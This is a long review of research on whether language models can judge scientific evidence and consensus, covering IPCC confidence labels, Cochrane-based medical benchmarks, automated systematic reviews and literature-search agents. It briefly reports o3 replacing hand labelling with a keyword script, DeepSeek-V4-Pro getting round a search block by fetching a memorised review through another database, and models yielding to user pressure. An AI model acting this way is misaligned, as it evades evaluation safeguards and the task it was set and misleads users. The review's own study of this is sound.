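These tests all check probabilities against facts. Testing whether a model can tell users how settled a question is among specialists requires a different benchmark, and some expert bodies publish ratings that could serve as one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, labels many of its statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The label reflects the quality and consistency of the evidence, so it is closer to a measure of consensus than to a probability.

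*ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 of these statements, removed the confidence labels from 300 of them and asked models to restore them. GPT-4 was right 47 percent of the time when given a few examples, compared with 36 percent for three educated people who were not climate specialists. The models tended to overstate confidence where the IPCC's was low or medium, which is where readers most need to be warned of uncertainty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 distinguished the confidence levels about twice as well in the report published before GPT-3.5's training ended as in the two published later. This suggests that they partly remembered the labels, though the reports' different topics could also explain the gap.

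In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, the same researchers, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), repeated the test with newer models. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7 percent from memory and 89.3 percent with web search, and take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC prints each label in brackets directly after the statement, and the paper doesn't describe keeping IPCC reports out of the search results. The model may simply have looked up the labels, in which case its score wouldn't show that it can judge the evidence itself.

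Longer reasoning didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence grew from 6 to 21 percent as the reasoning allowance rose from zero to 384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 42 to 45 percent with a short allowance, fell to 36 percent at 768 tokens and returned to 42 percent at the maximum. The early gain amounts to ten more correct answers on 300 statements and could be chance. Reasoning also raised overconfidence when the task was to reproduce an international cancer agency's ratings of how likely substances are to cause cancer.

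The wording of the statements reveals some of the labels. OpenAI's o3 refused to label the whole set by hand and instead wrote a short script that looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely". The script didn't weigh any evidence, but it was right 40.7 percent of the time, more often than the human volunteers.

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a model can judge the evidence itself in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. They took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, which also publishes confidence levels, and gave 19 open models increasing amounts of the experts' own material. More material usually helped when the user was neutral. But 54 percent of the claims are labeled "high", so always answering "high" would have beaten Mistral-7B, which scored 52.9 percent when given only the claim.

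The models often gave way when the user disagreed. Mistral-7B's score fell to 4.3 percent when the user said that leading climate scientists favoured a different level. It recovered to 38.1 percent with a summary of the evidence and to 58.6 percent with all the material. The last figure is a poor measure of how well the model judges evidence, because the full material includes the experts' explanation of the confidence level they chose. All 19 models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the largest current models may resist such pressure better.

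A cleaner test would use confidence levels from an assessment published after the model's training ended, exclude that assessment and any coverage of it from the search results, and let the agent find the underlying studies itself.

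## Reaching the conclusions of medical systematic reviews

Systematic reviewers do by hand what an agent would have to do with the ten documents, and they publish both their conclusion and the studies behind it. Researchers can therefore give a model those studies and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. In the most controlled test so far, the leading models did so about 60 percent of the time. Other researchers report that models match or beat people, but they mostly tested single steps, such as finding eligible studies or copying out their results.

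### How reviewers reach a conclusion

Reviewers start with a protocol, which sets the question, the databases to search and the kinds of study to include before anyone sees the results. This makes it harder to leave out studies that contradict a favoured answer.

They also work out which reports belong together, because one trial can produce a journal article, a registry entry and several follow-up papers. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *MetaRigor* that Cochrane's handbook treats the study, not the report, as the unit of a review. Counting three papers about one trial as three trials would repeat the mistake with the press release.

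Next, the reviewers extract each study's results and judge its risk of bias by checking, for example, whether many patients dropped out or whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the treatment. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers pool the results into one estimate.

Finally, reviewers rate how certain the evidence is, usually with the GRADE scheme, whose ratings run from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems, which *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) lists as risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and reporting bias. Indirectness means that the patients or outcomes differ from those in the question, and reporting bias means that unfavourable results may have gone unpublished.

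### Why counting significant trials misleads

Suppose three trials measure how many more points a painkiller takes off a 100-point pain score than a placebo does. Each result has a standard error, which estimates how far the result might be off by chance.

| | Effect | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 4 | 2.5 | −0.9 to 8.9 | 31% |
| Trial B | 5 | 3.0 | −0.9 to 10.9 | 21% |
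| Trial C | 3 | 2.0 | −0.9 to 6.9 | 48% |
| Pooled | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 6.4 | 100% |

No single trial is statistically significant, since every interval includes zero. Anyone counting significant trials would get none out of three and might conclude that the drug doesn't work. Pooling instead averages the effects, giving more weight to the more precise trials:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

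Here yᵢ is the effect in trial i and SEᵢ is its standard error. The pooled interval excludes zero, so together the trials are good evidence of a small benefit. Polzak and colleagues describe a real case with three trials in which untrained bystanders either gave continuous chest compressions or paused for rescue breaths. No trial found a significant difference in survival, but the pooled result favoured continuous compressions by 21 percent, with an interval from 1 to 46 percent. One of the models they tested answered "no difference" because none of the three trials had found a significant one.

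Counting can also lead to the opposite error, suggesting a benefit when the pooled result is inconclusive. Suppose two small trials each find a 10-point benefit with a standard error of 4, and a large trial finds no benefit with a standard error of 1. The count is two to one in favour, but the pooled effect is only 1.1 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.0.

That formula assumes all trials measure the same true effect. Reviewers often use a random-effects model instead, which lets the true effect differ between trials and so gives small trials more weight. The usual version gives 5.9 points here, with an interval from −2.0 to 13.9. Neither result is significant, but the best estimates are far apart, so someone has to decide which assumption fits the trials.

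### MedEvidence

Polzak and colleagues' test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, which are based on 329 articles. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model reads the studies, explains its reasoning and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. The researchers tested 25 models, the newest from 2025.

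| Model | With the studies | Studies in shuffled order | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 58.0% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.4% | 54.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8% | 50.0% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 36.8% | 35.6% | 11.6% |

These scores are all multiples of 0.4 percent, which fits 250 questions but not 284. The models clearly used the studies, because every model tested without them did much worse.

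Three clinicians outside the research each answered 20 questions from the same material, taking about ten minutes per question. They averaged 72 percent, and the best scored 75 percent, or 15 out of 20. A model with a true accuracy of 62 percent would score at least that well about 18 percent of the time, so the sample is too small to show that the clinicians were better. The results do suggest that careful readers with limited time also fall well short of perfect agreement with Cochrane.

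Shuffling the studies lowered all five scores, but chance could explain the drops. This fits the weak order effects in other tests where models were given the evidence. Accuracy fell as the studies got longer, except in models with more than 100 billion parameters. The number of studies made no clear difference. No model reached 60 percent even on questions with a single study, so combining sources can't be the only difficulty.

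Reasoning had no consistent effect. DeepSeek V3 beat R1, its reasoning counterpart, but Llama 3.3 70B improved from 49.2 to 58.0 percent after training on R1's reasoning. Extra training on medical material (medical fine-tuning) usually lowered accuracy, though some of that loss has more to do with answer format than medical judgement. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, a medical model, answered 60.0 percent of questions correctly when every source was an abstract and 3.2 percent when every source was a full article. It often failed to give its answer in the required form, which counted as wrong. Format matters for general models too, since three worked examples raised Llama 4 Maverick from 44.8 to 63.2 percent.

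### Two mistakes by one model

One question is whether clinicians see more cognitive improvement in people with multiple sclerosis who take cholinesterase inhibitors, a type of dementia drug, than in those who take a placebo. The first of two trials found a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.036). The second, larger trial found a benefit that was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). DeepSeek R1 called the results conflicting and chose "uncertain effect".

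The two trials found effects in the same direction. One trial's p-value of 0.036 corresponds to a result 2.10 standard errors from zero, and the other's p-value of 0.097 corresponds to 1.66. If we weight the trials equally, the combined result is (2.10 + 1.66) / √2, or 2.66 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.008. The Cochrane reviewers pooled the trials properly, found a significant effect and answered "higher".

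R1 made the opposite mistake on another question. A trial of the drug doxepin in people with Parkinson's disease found a significant reduction in fatigue (p = 0.02), and R1 answered "lower". The reviewers answered "insufficient data" because the trial had only 12 patients. In both cases R1 seems to have treated p = 0.05 as a line between true and false, so it gave too little weight to the two trials in the first case and too much to the small trial in the second.

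### How strong is the evidence that models lack scepticism?

Polzak and colleagues conclude that every model relied too heavily on low-quality findings. Accuracy rose with each step in the reviewers' GRADE ratings, from very low to high certainty. The possible answers included two that let a model decline to draw a conclusion, but models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference".

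These two findings overlap. Reviewers mostly reach "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" when the evidence is poor, so a model that avoids those answers will automatically do worse when certainty is low. The researchers also didn't vary a study's quality while keeping its results the same, whereas the office-chat experiment did so with impossible statistics.

Accuracy also depended on whether the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92 percent of the time when all of them agreed and 41 percent when none did. But DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study showed, by answering the question from that study alone. Clinicians agreed with these judgments 74 percent of the time. When a question had only one study, the model read the same article both times and would tend to give the same answer, so part of the gap comes from how agreement was measured.

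Asking models to be sceptical didn't help. The researchers told them to note each study's design and population and to grade its evidence before answering. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20 points. In this version the model answered from its own summaries rather than the articles, and those summaries may have left out details it needed.

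Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) report a related failure in *MedMeta*, which tested models on 81 published meta-analyses (reviews that pool results statistically). Every model accepted factually incorrect evidence and worked it into a coherent but false conclusion.

### When a model and the reviewers disagree

MedEvidence counts every disagreement with Cochrane as a model error, but some may arise because the model lacked information the reviewers had. Models received only the abstracts of 215 of the 329 articles, so the reviewers may have lowered their certainty because of a flaw mentioned only in the full article. Polzak and colleagues also accepted a question if studies carrying 75 percent of the weight in the pooled result had usable data, so up to a quarter of the evidence, by weight, could be missing.

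The line between "no difference" and "uncertain effect" is also debatable. One question is whether drains prevent lymphocysts, pockets of fluid that can form after surgery. In one trial, 18 percent of patients with drains had free fluid, compared with 36 percent of those without, but the patients with drains had more complications. A second trial found no significant difference. The reviewers pooled the trials, found no significant difference and concluded "no difference". None of the models chose that answer, and DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect". A non-significant result doesn't show that two treatments are equal, so a statistician could reasonably prefer DeepSeek's answer.

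Turning a conclusion into a question can drop an important detail. The reviewers concluded that two doses of the cholera vaccine Dukoral, "with or without a booster dose", reduce cases at two years. According to DeepSeek V3, the only trial with two-year results found no protection from two doses alone and 61 percent protection after a booster. The model wrongly answered that the vaccine raises the risk, because it compared two doses with three instead of with a placebo. Still, a doctor would find its account of the trial more useful than the official answer, "lower".

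Reviews can also miss studies or go out of date, and an automated system has provided some of the best evidence of this.

### Twelve reviews in two days

Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues built otto-SR, which uses GPT-4.1 to screen studies and o3-mini to extract data. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, a task the developers estimate would require about 12 years of human work.

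The revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. On 32,357 search results from five reviews, otto-SR found 96.7 percent of the eligible studies, while the researchers found 81.7 percent. It rejected ineligible studies about as well as the researchers did. It extracted 93.1 percent of 4,495 data points correctly, compared with 79.7 percent for the researchers. Its risk-of-bias ratings also agreed closely with the reference ratings.

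The team then ran it on 146,276 search results for the 12 reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with the 64 the original reviewers had included. Some of the extra studies must be newer than the reviews, but the developers estimate that the reviewers had missed a median of two studies per review. With the new data, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and a third lost one, so a model that disagreed with one of those three original reviews might have been right.

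Two human reviewers still checked every discrepancy before the team pooled the results. They probably had a lot to check, because otto-SR wrongly accepted 2.1 percent of ineligible search results in the first test. At that rate, it would have wrongly accepted about 3,000 of the 146,276 search results, far more than the 114 eligible studies.

Justin Clark of Bond University objected that the first version of Otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (*Nature* news story, quoted in Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). The developers have since added risk-of-bias assessment, but they did not test the tool on writing a conclusion or rating its certainty. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the tool had not been released as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

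*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found extraction harder when it tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on trials in three areas of medicine. The models' extractions were mostly correct but consistently left out key information. Omitting a trial from a pooled analysis can matter as much as entering a wrong number.

### The cancer study

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) examined whether models could help to identify microbes that cause cancer. Researchers in South Africa chose 24 papers on a disputed link between breast cancer and a virus resembling one that causes tumours in mice. For each paper, four models and three experts from a panel answered a long questionnaire about its methods, findings and reliability.

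The researchers tested whether adding a model to the panel reduced the experts' agreement. Adding GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano made no detectable difference overall, so the researchers call both indistinguishable from experts. Two Gemini models did reduce agreement, partly because they too often accepted that a paper met the criteria for a cause of cancer.

With only 24 papers, the test could have missed a modest difference. GPT-5 also scored the written answers, including its own, although it didn't know which model had written them. The models were persistently weak at judging methods and spotting contradictions within a paper, both of which matter a great deal in a systematic review. The models also agreed with one another more than the experts did, so agreement among several models is less reassuring than agreement among several experts.

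The researchers say that their results support automated evidence synthesis, but each model read one paper at a time and never combined the papers' findings. They plan to add a final step that weighs all the papers on a microbe, which is the step MedEvidence tests.

### Does structure explain the difference?

The same model, GPT-4.1, screens studies in otto-SR and matched only 60.4 percent of Cochrane's conclusions in MedEvidence, so the difference between the two results can't come from a better model. Deciding whether a study meets written rules is easier than deciding what several studies show together, and otto-SR left the second task to people and statistical software.

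In the replies that Polzak and colleagues print, the models compared the studies' conclusions and did not try to combine their numbers, which suggests that pooling the numbers would fix some errors. A program given the results in a table would answer the chest-compression and multiple-sclerosis questions correctly. It would not help much with questions whose answer is "uncertain effect", where models did worst, because the reviewers' doubts there often concern missing data or unblinded assessors.

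Pooling also can't correct a poor choice of studies. Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (*AutoSynthesis*, 2026) built a system that searches for studies, extracts their results and pools them with a random-effects model. They used it to test whether messages written by language models persuade people more than other messages do. Its pooled standardised effect was 0.143 (interval 0.059 to 0.226), while a review by human experts had found 0.020. The system included five of the experts' seven studies and three others, one of which measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages changed their minds.

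Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. That is a generous standard for effects this small. Readers would conclude from the automated review that language models have a modest advantage, but from the experts' review that they have almost none.

MetaRigor, a system by Xie and colleagues, gives the best indication of how much structure helps. A model interprets the text, while ordinary programs do the calculations, apply fixed rules and check that each number comes from a real place in the source. The system also records the comparison, population, outcome and time point for each result, because a correctly copied number can still be the wrong one for the question. In a test of the later stages on a small sample of seven reviews, it scored 77.0 percent, about 10 points more than the strongest rival system.

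Its ratings of certainty were less reliable, matching the reference for 80.2 percent of GRADE domains. If errors in the five domains were independent, all five would be right 33 percent of the time, though errors probably cluster in the harder reviews.

Nobody seems to have run the most direct comparison, which would have one model answer from the MedEvidence studies twice, once by reading them freely and once by filling in a table for a program to pool.

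### Safeguards that few researchers report

Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues surveyed 229 studies that had tested language models on systematic-review tasks (*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, June 2026). They looked at 440 separate tests in those studies and found only one in which the researchers reported locking the test set, which means setting the test questions aside before adjusting the instructions to the model.

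Without this safeguard, a team can choose the instructions that happen to suit its test. Suppose a team tries 20 sets of instructions on the same 250 questions, and each set has a true accuracy of 60 percent. If the sets' errors were unrelated, the best set would score about 66 percent by luck. In practice the errors would overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

Some researchers may have locked their test sets without saying so. The studies also reported other things poorly, averaging 0.30 out of 1 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about the protocol. In 64.8 percent of the tests, the researchers claimed that the model outperformed what they compared it with.

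### Results from late 2026

Leakage is a particular problem when an agent can search, because it may find the published review and copy the conclusion. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this leakage using 268 Cochrane reviews published after the tested models' training data ended. It compared agents that could search freely with agents whose search software blocked the review itself, pages that mentioned Cochrane and anything published after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got round an early version of the block by using an identifier it had memorised to request a review through another database.

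The score, called F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's statements that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Recall is the share of the reviewers' points that the agent covers. If the review supports six of an agent's ten statements and contradicts one, the agent's precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. If the agent also covers half of the reviewers' points, its F1 is 0.52.

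OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.508 with free access and 0.337 with the block, so a third of its score depended on material the block removed. Among newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the block. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95. True statements count against precision and lower the score if the review's summary doesn't mention them, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.411 doesn't mean that 59 percent of what it wrote was wrong.

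When Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs, they found synthesis errors in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6. Some agents overstated evidence that the reviewers had rated very uncertain, and some gave effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. A table linking each number to its source would reveal the invented effect sizes, but not the overstated evidence.

They also tested public services, which could still access the reviews. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, and 50.8 percent of its answers contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. The share for Google's AI Overviews was 56.3 percent. A language model did the grading, and small grading errors can greatly affect these rates. If it wrongly marked 3 percent of statements as contradictions, 46 percent of answers with 20 statements would appear to contain one. Two medical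 doctors who graded the same statements agreed on only 69 percent of them.

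## Establishing scientific consensus from the open literature

A system that searches the open literature must decide which papers matter and when to stop looking, choices that researchers have already made when they give a model the studies from a Cochrane review. It must also decide how to interpret a search that finds nothing. If it finds no paper reporting that one protein activates another, the claim could be false, or the search could have missed the relevant papers.

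Ai and colleagues built ProClaim-eval to test how well systems judge whether the literature as a whole supports or refutes a claim. It contains 718 single-sentence claims, labeled according to what the curators of five databases did with their entries.

| Database | Subject | Support / refute | Labelled "support" | Labelled "refute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB | Proteins that carry signals between cells | 184 / 121 | Curators added the pair in 2025, citing at least two publications | Curators rejected a pair listed in 2020, on specific grounds |
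| ExTRI | Proteins that switch genes on or off | 49 / 76 | At least five papers agree on the direction | Every curated sentence denies the effect |
| SIGNOR | Proteins that activate or inhibit each other | 38 / 63 | Experts confirmed the interaction | Curators removed it, or the claim reverses a confirmed effect |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive | Planets around other stars | 55 / 47 | Confirmed in 2024 or later, with at least two publications | Refuted planet or false positive |
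| NUBASE2020 | Unusually long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei | 77 / 8 | Measured state, discovered in 2015 or later | Reported, then shown not to exist |

The "refute" label covers different search problems. In SIGNOR, 33 of the 63 refuted claims are true statements with "activates" and "inhibits" swapped, so a search can find papers that report the opposite. A rejected ConnectomeDB pair is probably harder to refute, because the paper that led to its inclusion in the database is usually still in the literature and can look like support.

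### When finding nothing counts as a refutation

On SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the label on just over 55 percent of claims from memory. Agreement rose to 60.3 percent when the model had one abstract chosen by experts, but with the top five abstracts from a search it was 52.2 percent, slightly lower than from memory.

In both conditions the model answered "refute" too often, and its instructions encouraged this. Ai and colleagues told every system to answer "refute" if the papers contradicted the claim or if a thorough search found nothing to substantiate it. Finding nothing is a reasonable ground for "refute" after a thorough search, but not after reading five abstracts.

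How much an empty search should count depends on how much the search would normally find. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, *k* papers support it, and the search finds each of them with probability *r*. If it is false, no paper supports it. When the search finds no support, the probability that the claim is true is

(1 − r)ᵏ / (1 + (1 − r)ᵏ)

*Large Knowledge Model* (2026) gives realistic values for *r*. On 279 scientific claims, an existing search system found 34.4 percent of the known supporting papers when it returned 50 papers per claim. At that rate, a claim that would have one supporting paper if true still has a 40 percent chance of being true after an empty search, and a claim that would have five has an 11 percent chance. The paper's new system found 75.8 percent, which lowers the 40 percent chance to 19 percent. The formula is optimistic, since one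 badly worded query can miss all five papers.

The older system also found a larger share of the contradicting papers (47.4 percent) than of the supporting ones, so an agent relying on it would be biased towards "refute" even if it read everything correctly.

Agents that run long investigations also miss many relevant papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 20.9 percent of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and the best of three newer ones found 25.1 percent. An agent can miss most of the papers on a topic and still find those that bear on a particular claim, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that none exist.

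When Ai and colleagues searched an academic search engine for the full sentence of each nuclear claim, they found no paper for 83 of the 85 claims. FIRE, a fact-checking system that searches until the model is confident, agreed with 8 percent of the labels. Its scores imply that it identified only 2 of the 77 real nuclear states. It abstained on 12 percent of the claims, so it presumably rejected most of the other 75 real states.

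Better search fixes some of these errors without changing how the model reasons. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool that writes up to seven queries per question and returns the relevant sentences from the papers it finds. On an earlier set of 419 claims from SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB, the tool raised the score of a single-prompt verifier from 51 to 66 percent. It raised the score of ProClaim, Ai and colleagues' much more elaborate agent, from 75 to 80 percent, so the gap between the two narrowed from 24 points to 14.

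### ProClaim on one claim

One of the SIGNOR claims is "CSK directly activates SRC". Both are enzymes, and the label is "refute", since CSK is known for inhibiting SRC. ProClaim would work through the claim like this:

1. The main agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, splits the claim into one to five simpler statements and adds alternative names, such as "C-terminal Src kinase" for CSK.
2. It searches PubMed and Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.
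3. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reads each paper, in full where possible, and writes down the relevant facts. It labels each fact as supporting, refuting or neutral and links it to the paper. "CSK lowers the activity of SRC" would count as refuting.
4. Software stores the facts in a file outside the main model's input and drops papers that yielded only neutral facts.
5. A separate program, the judge, scores from 0 to 1 whether the record is sufficient. At 0.8 or above, the agent stops and answers "support", "refute" or "uncertain".
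6. Below 0.8, the agent writes new queries aimed at what is missing and goes round again, for up to four rounds.

The file keeps each fact exactly as Qwen wrote it, no matter how long the search runs. Without such a file, an agent has to find the same facts again in an input that keeps growing.

In step 6, ProClaim can also use Semantic Scholar to recommend papers like those it already has. Papers with at least one supporting fact serve as positive examples, and papers with only refuting facts serve as negative examples. This may offset the tendency to refute too much, but it is worrying because it would steer the search away from refuting papers when a claim is disputed.

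### Does ProClaim beat general agents?

Ai and colleagues compared ProClaim with OpenScholar and PaperQA2, which answer questions using research papers, and with the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking turned off. The table gives the percentage of labels each system matched, with the percentage of abstentions in brackets.

| | SIGNOR | ConnectomeDB | ExTRI | NASA | NUBASE |
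|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 63 (26) | 53 (25) | 21 (66) | 7 (89) | 5 (95) |
| Five abstracts | 66 (10) | 48 (12) | 60 (6) | 36 (55) | 13 (32) |
| OpenScholar | 36 (58) | 50 (32) | 22 (73) | 3 (96) | 2 (98) |
| PaperQA2 | 71 (11) | 70 (8) | 79 (13) | 69 (17) | 19 (33) |
| Claude Code | 83 (4) | 74 (5) | 82 (10) | 55 (33) | 22 (65) |
| Codex | 86 (4) | 74 (3) | 79 (10) | 57 (28) | 19 (59) |
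| ProClaim | 80 (12) | 78 (5) | 72 (14) | 66 (14) | 52 (36) |

Across all 718 claims, ProClaim matched 73 percent of the labels, compared with 68 percent for each of the two general agents. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.022), and Ai and colleagues present it as an advantage over general agents.

Most of that advantage comes from nuclear physics. ProClaim got 34 more claims right than Claude Code, 25 of them in NUBASE, and 36 more than Codex, 28 of them in NUBASE. On the other 633 claims, it leads Claude Code by nine and Codex by eight, a little more than one percentage point in each case. NUBASE is also an unusual test, because a program that always answered "support" would score 91 percent on it, compared with ProClaim's 52.

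The general agents did worse there largely because they abstained, which counts as an error. Across all five sets, ProClaim was right on about 83 percent of the claims it answered, Claude Code on 82 percent and Codex on 79 percent. The results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that ProClaim reaches a correct verdict more often where papers are hard to find. In two of the three biology sets, a general agent with the same search tools did better than ProClaim.

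ProClaim also used more computing. Its main agent processed an average of about 740,000 input tokens per claim, compared with about 280,000 for each general agent, although much of ProClaim's input was its own log, which it rereads at every step. Ai and colleagues turned off web search for Claude Code and Codex, so results could differ in normal use. Newer models with thinking turned on might also need less of ProClaim's scaffolding.

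### What the stored record adds

To isolate the effect of the record, Ai and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 the papers that ProClaim had found for 40 claims from each set. Sonnet matched 65 percent of the labels when it read the abstracts, 70 percent with full texts where available, and 77 percent with only the extracted facts, the same score as ProClaim on these claims.

Qwen does part of the judging by attaching a position to each fact, which lets the main model count the facts on each side. This count helps when the facts are independent. But the record links each fact only to its paper, and the procedure doesn't check whether several papers report the same experiment. Papers that do would appear to be separate support, like the press-release pages.

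A second comparison tested an agent that had the same search tools and the same simpler statements but no record. It scored 60 percent. Giving it extracted facts raised its score only to 63 percent, slightly below what Sonnet scored by reading only the abstracts of ProClaim's papers. ProClaim had probably found better papers, either because its record guided the later searches or because it did more work.

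### When to stop searching

ProClaim's usual judge is a small neural network that takes ten features of the record as input, such as how many papers contradict the claim, how often other papers cite them and how recent they are. Ai and colleagues tested other stopping rules in its place on the same 200 claims.

| Stopping rule | Labels matched | Average number of checks before stopping |
|---|---|---|
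| Told to use all four rounds | 65.0% | 3.1 |
| Judge always says "continue" | 68.5% | 2.9 |
| Judge gives a random score | 69.5% | 2.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B as judge | 68.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 72.5% | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 75.5% | 2.3 |
| Trained network as judge | 77.0% | 2.7 |

Ai and colleagues stress that the trained network beat the fixed number of rounds by 12 points. But the fixed rule is a weak baseline, since it did worse than a random score, and the agent often ignored it and stopped early. The network beat the random score by 7.5 points, a difference they did not test for significance. The network got only three more claims right than Sonnet did as judge, and Sonnet stopped sooner. A sensible judge probably helps, but there is little evidence that it needs special training.

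The network might also stop too early on disputed claims. Its training examples were groups of papers that Ai and colleagues had labelled "sufficient" or "insufficient". They measured conflict by the smaller side's share of the papers that took a position:

minority ratio = min(supporting, refuting) / (supporting + refuting)

A group counted as conflicting only if its ratio was at least 0.5. The ratio can't exceed 0.5, so only an exact tie qualified. The ten documents about a treatment have a ratio of 0.3, so they would count as settled under this rule.

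### Searches that follow their first results

An agent whose first paper supports a claim may write similar queries, open more supporting papers and stop before it reaches the opposing ones. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this using a set of documents fixed in advance, each scored from −1 to 1 for how strongly it opposed or supported a claim. They compared the average score of all the documents with the average of those the agent opened. For example, if each yes scores 1 and each no scores −1, the ten documents about a treatment average 0.4, but an agent that opened only the press-release pages would get an average of 1.

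Researchers ran a public research agent on 36 contested questions, with either the supporting or the opposing documents ranked first. After two documents, reversing the ranking changed the average stance by 0.58. The average fell into the wrong category (positive, neutral or negative) 49 percent of the time. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64 percent of the paired runs, although each pair had started with the same query.

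Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction. A model first predicts the score of every available document, and each document that the agent opens then adjusts the average prediction m̄:

estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

N is the number of documents and K is the maximum number the agent can open. Yₜ is the true score of the document opened in round t, mₜ is its predicted score, pₜ is the probability that the agent would choose it, and sₜ is the probability that the search would reach round t. Suppose there are ten documents, all with a predicted score of 0.1, and the agent opens one, which fully supports the claim. If its high rank gave it a 20 percent chance of being chosen, the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.55. If it had the same 10 percent chance as every other document, the estimate rises to 1. Documents that the ranking favours therefore count for less than they would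 if all were equally likely to be chosen. Estimates from so few documents vary widely, so the researchers move them part of the way back towards the prediction.

The correction cut the average error from 0.57 to 0.23 and the share of wrong categories from 49 to 31 percent. The predictions alone, made without opening any source, had an error of 0.24 and were in the wrong category 33 percent of the time, so nearly all of the gain came from looking over the whole set, even roughly. An agent on the open web doesn't have the whole set or the selection probabilities, but it could at least classify every search result from its abstract before choosing which to read.

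In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues used questions from medical reviews and varied how two small open models chose papers and when they stopped. The effect of paper choice was fairly consistent across repeated runs (correlation about 0.68), but the effect of stopping was not (about 0.10). This suggests that paper choice causes more systematic bias than stopping does, though larger models may differ.

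### Questions that scientists still dispute

Ai and colleagues deliberately kept unresolved disputes out of ProClaim-eval, so a good score shows that a system can recover settled answers, but not that it would recognise a dispute. They left out gene claims with a mixed record, nuclear states whose existence is uncertain, and planets flagged as controversial. The test has no label for disputes, unlike *MiroEval* (2026), a test of research agents that has a "conflict" label for statements on which sources disagree. ProClaim-eval's claims also follow five sentence templates with no qualifications, so a system never has to detect that a result holds only in some patients or at some doses.

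Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, examined a decades-old dispute among physicists over why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures too high for the standard theory of superconductivity to explain. The researchers collected about 180,000 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. Guided by 25 examples from experts, GPT-5 mini rated each paper's support for each of nine possible mechanisms on a scale from 0 to 5. It found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

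The result shows how support for each explanation of superconductivity varies by material and over time. Before the late 1980s, most papers favoured the standard explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. After physicists discovered copper-based superconductors, support spread over several rival mechanisms. For a live dispute, this breakdown is more useful than a single verdict of "support" or "refute".

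The map's accuracy is hard to judge because there is no reference answer. Cheng and colleagues rescored 50 papers with reworded prompts, different settings and other OpenAI models. The overall pattern held, and changing the model made the largest difference. But different models can misread a paper in the same way. The researchers also note that many of the patterns match what specialists already believe, which is reassuring, though a model could have learned those beliefs in training.

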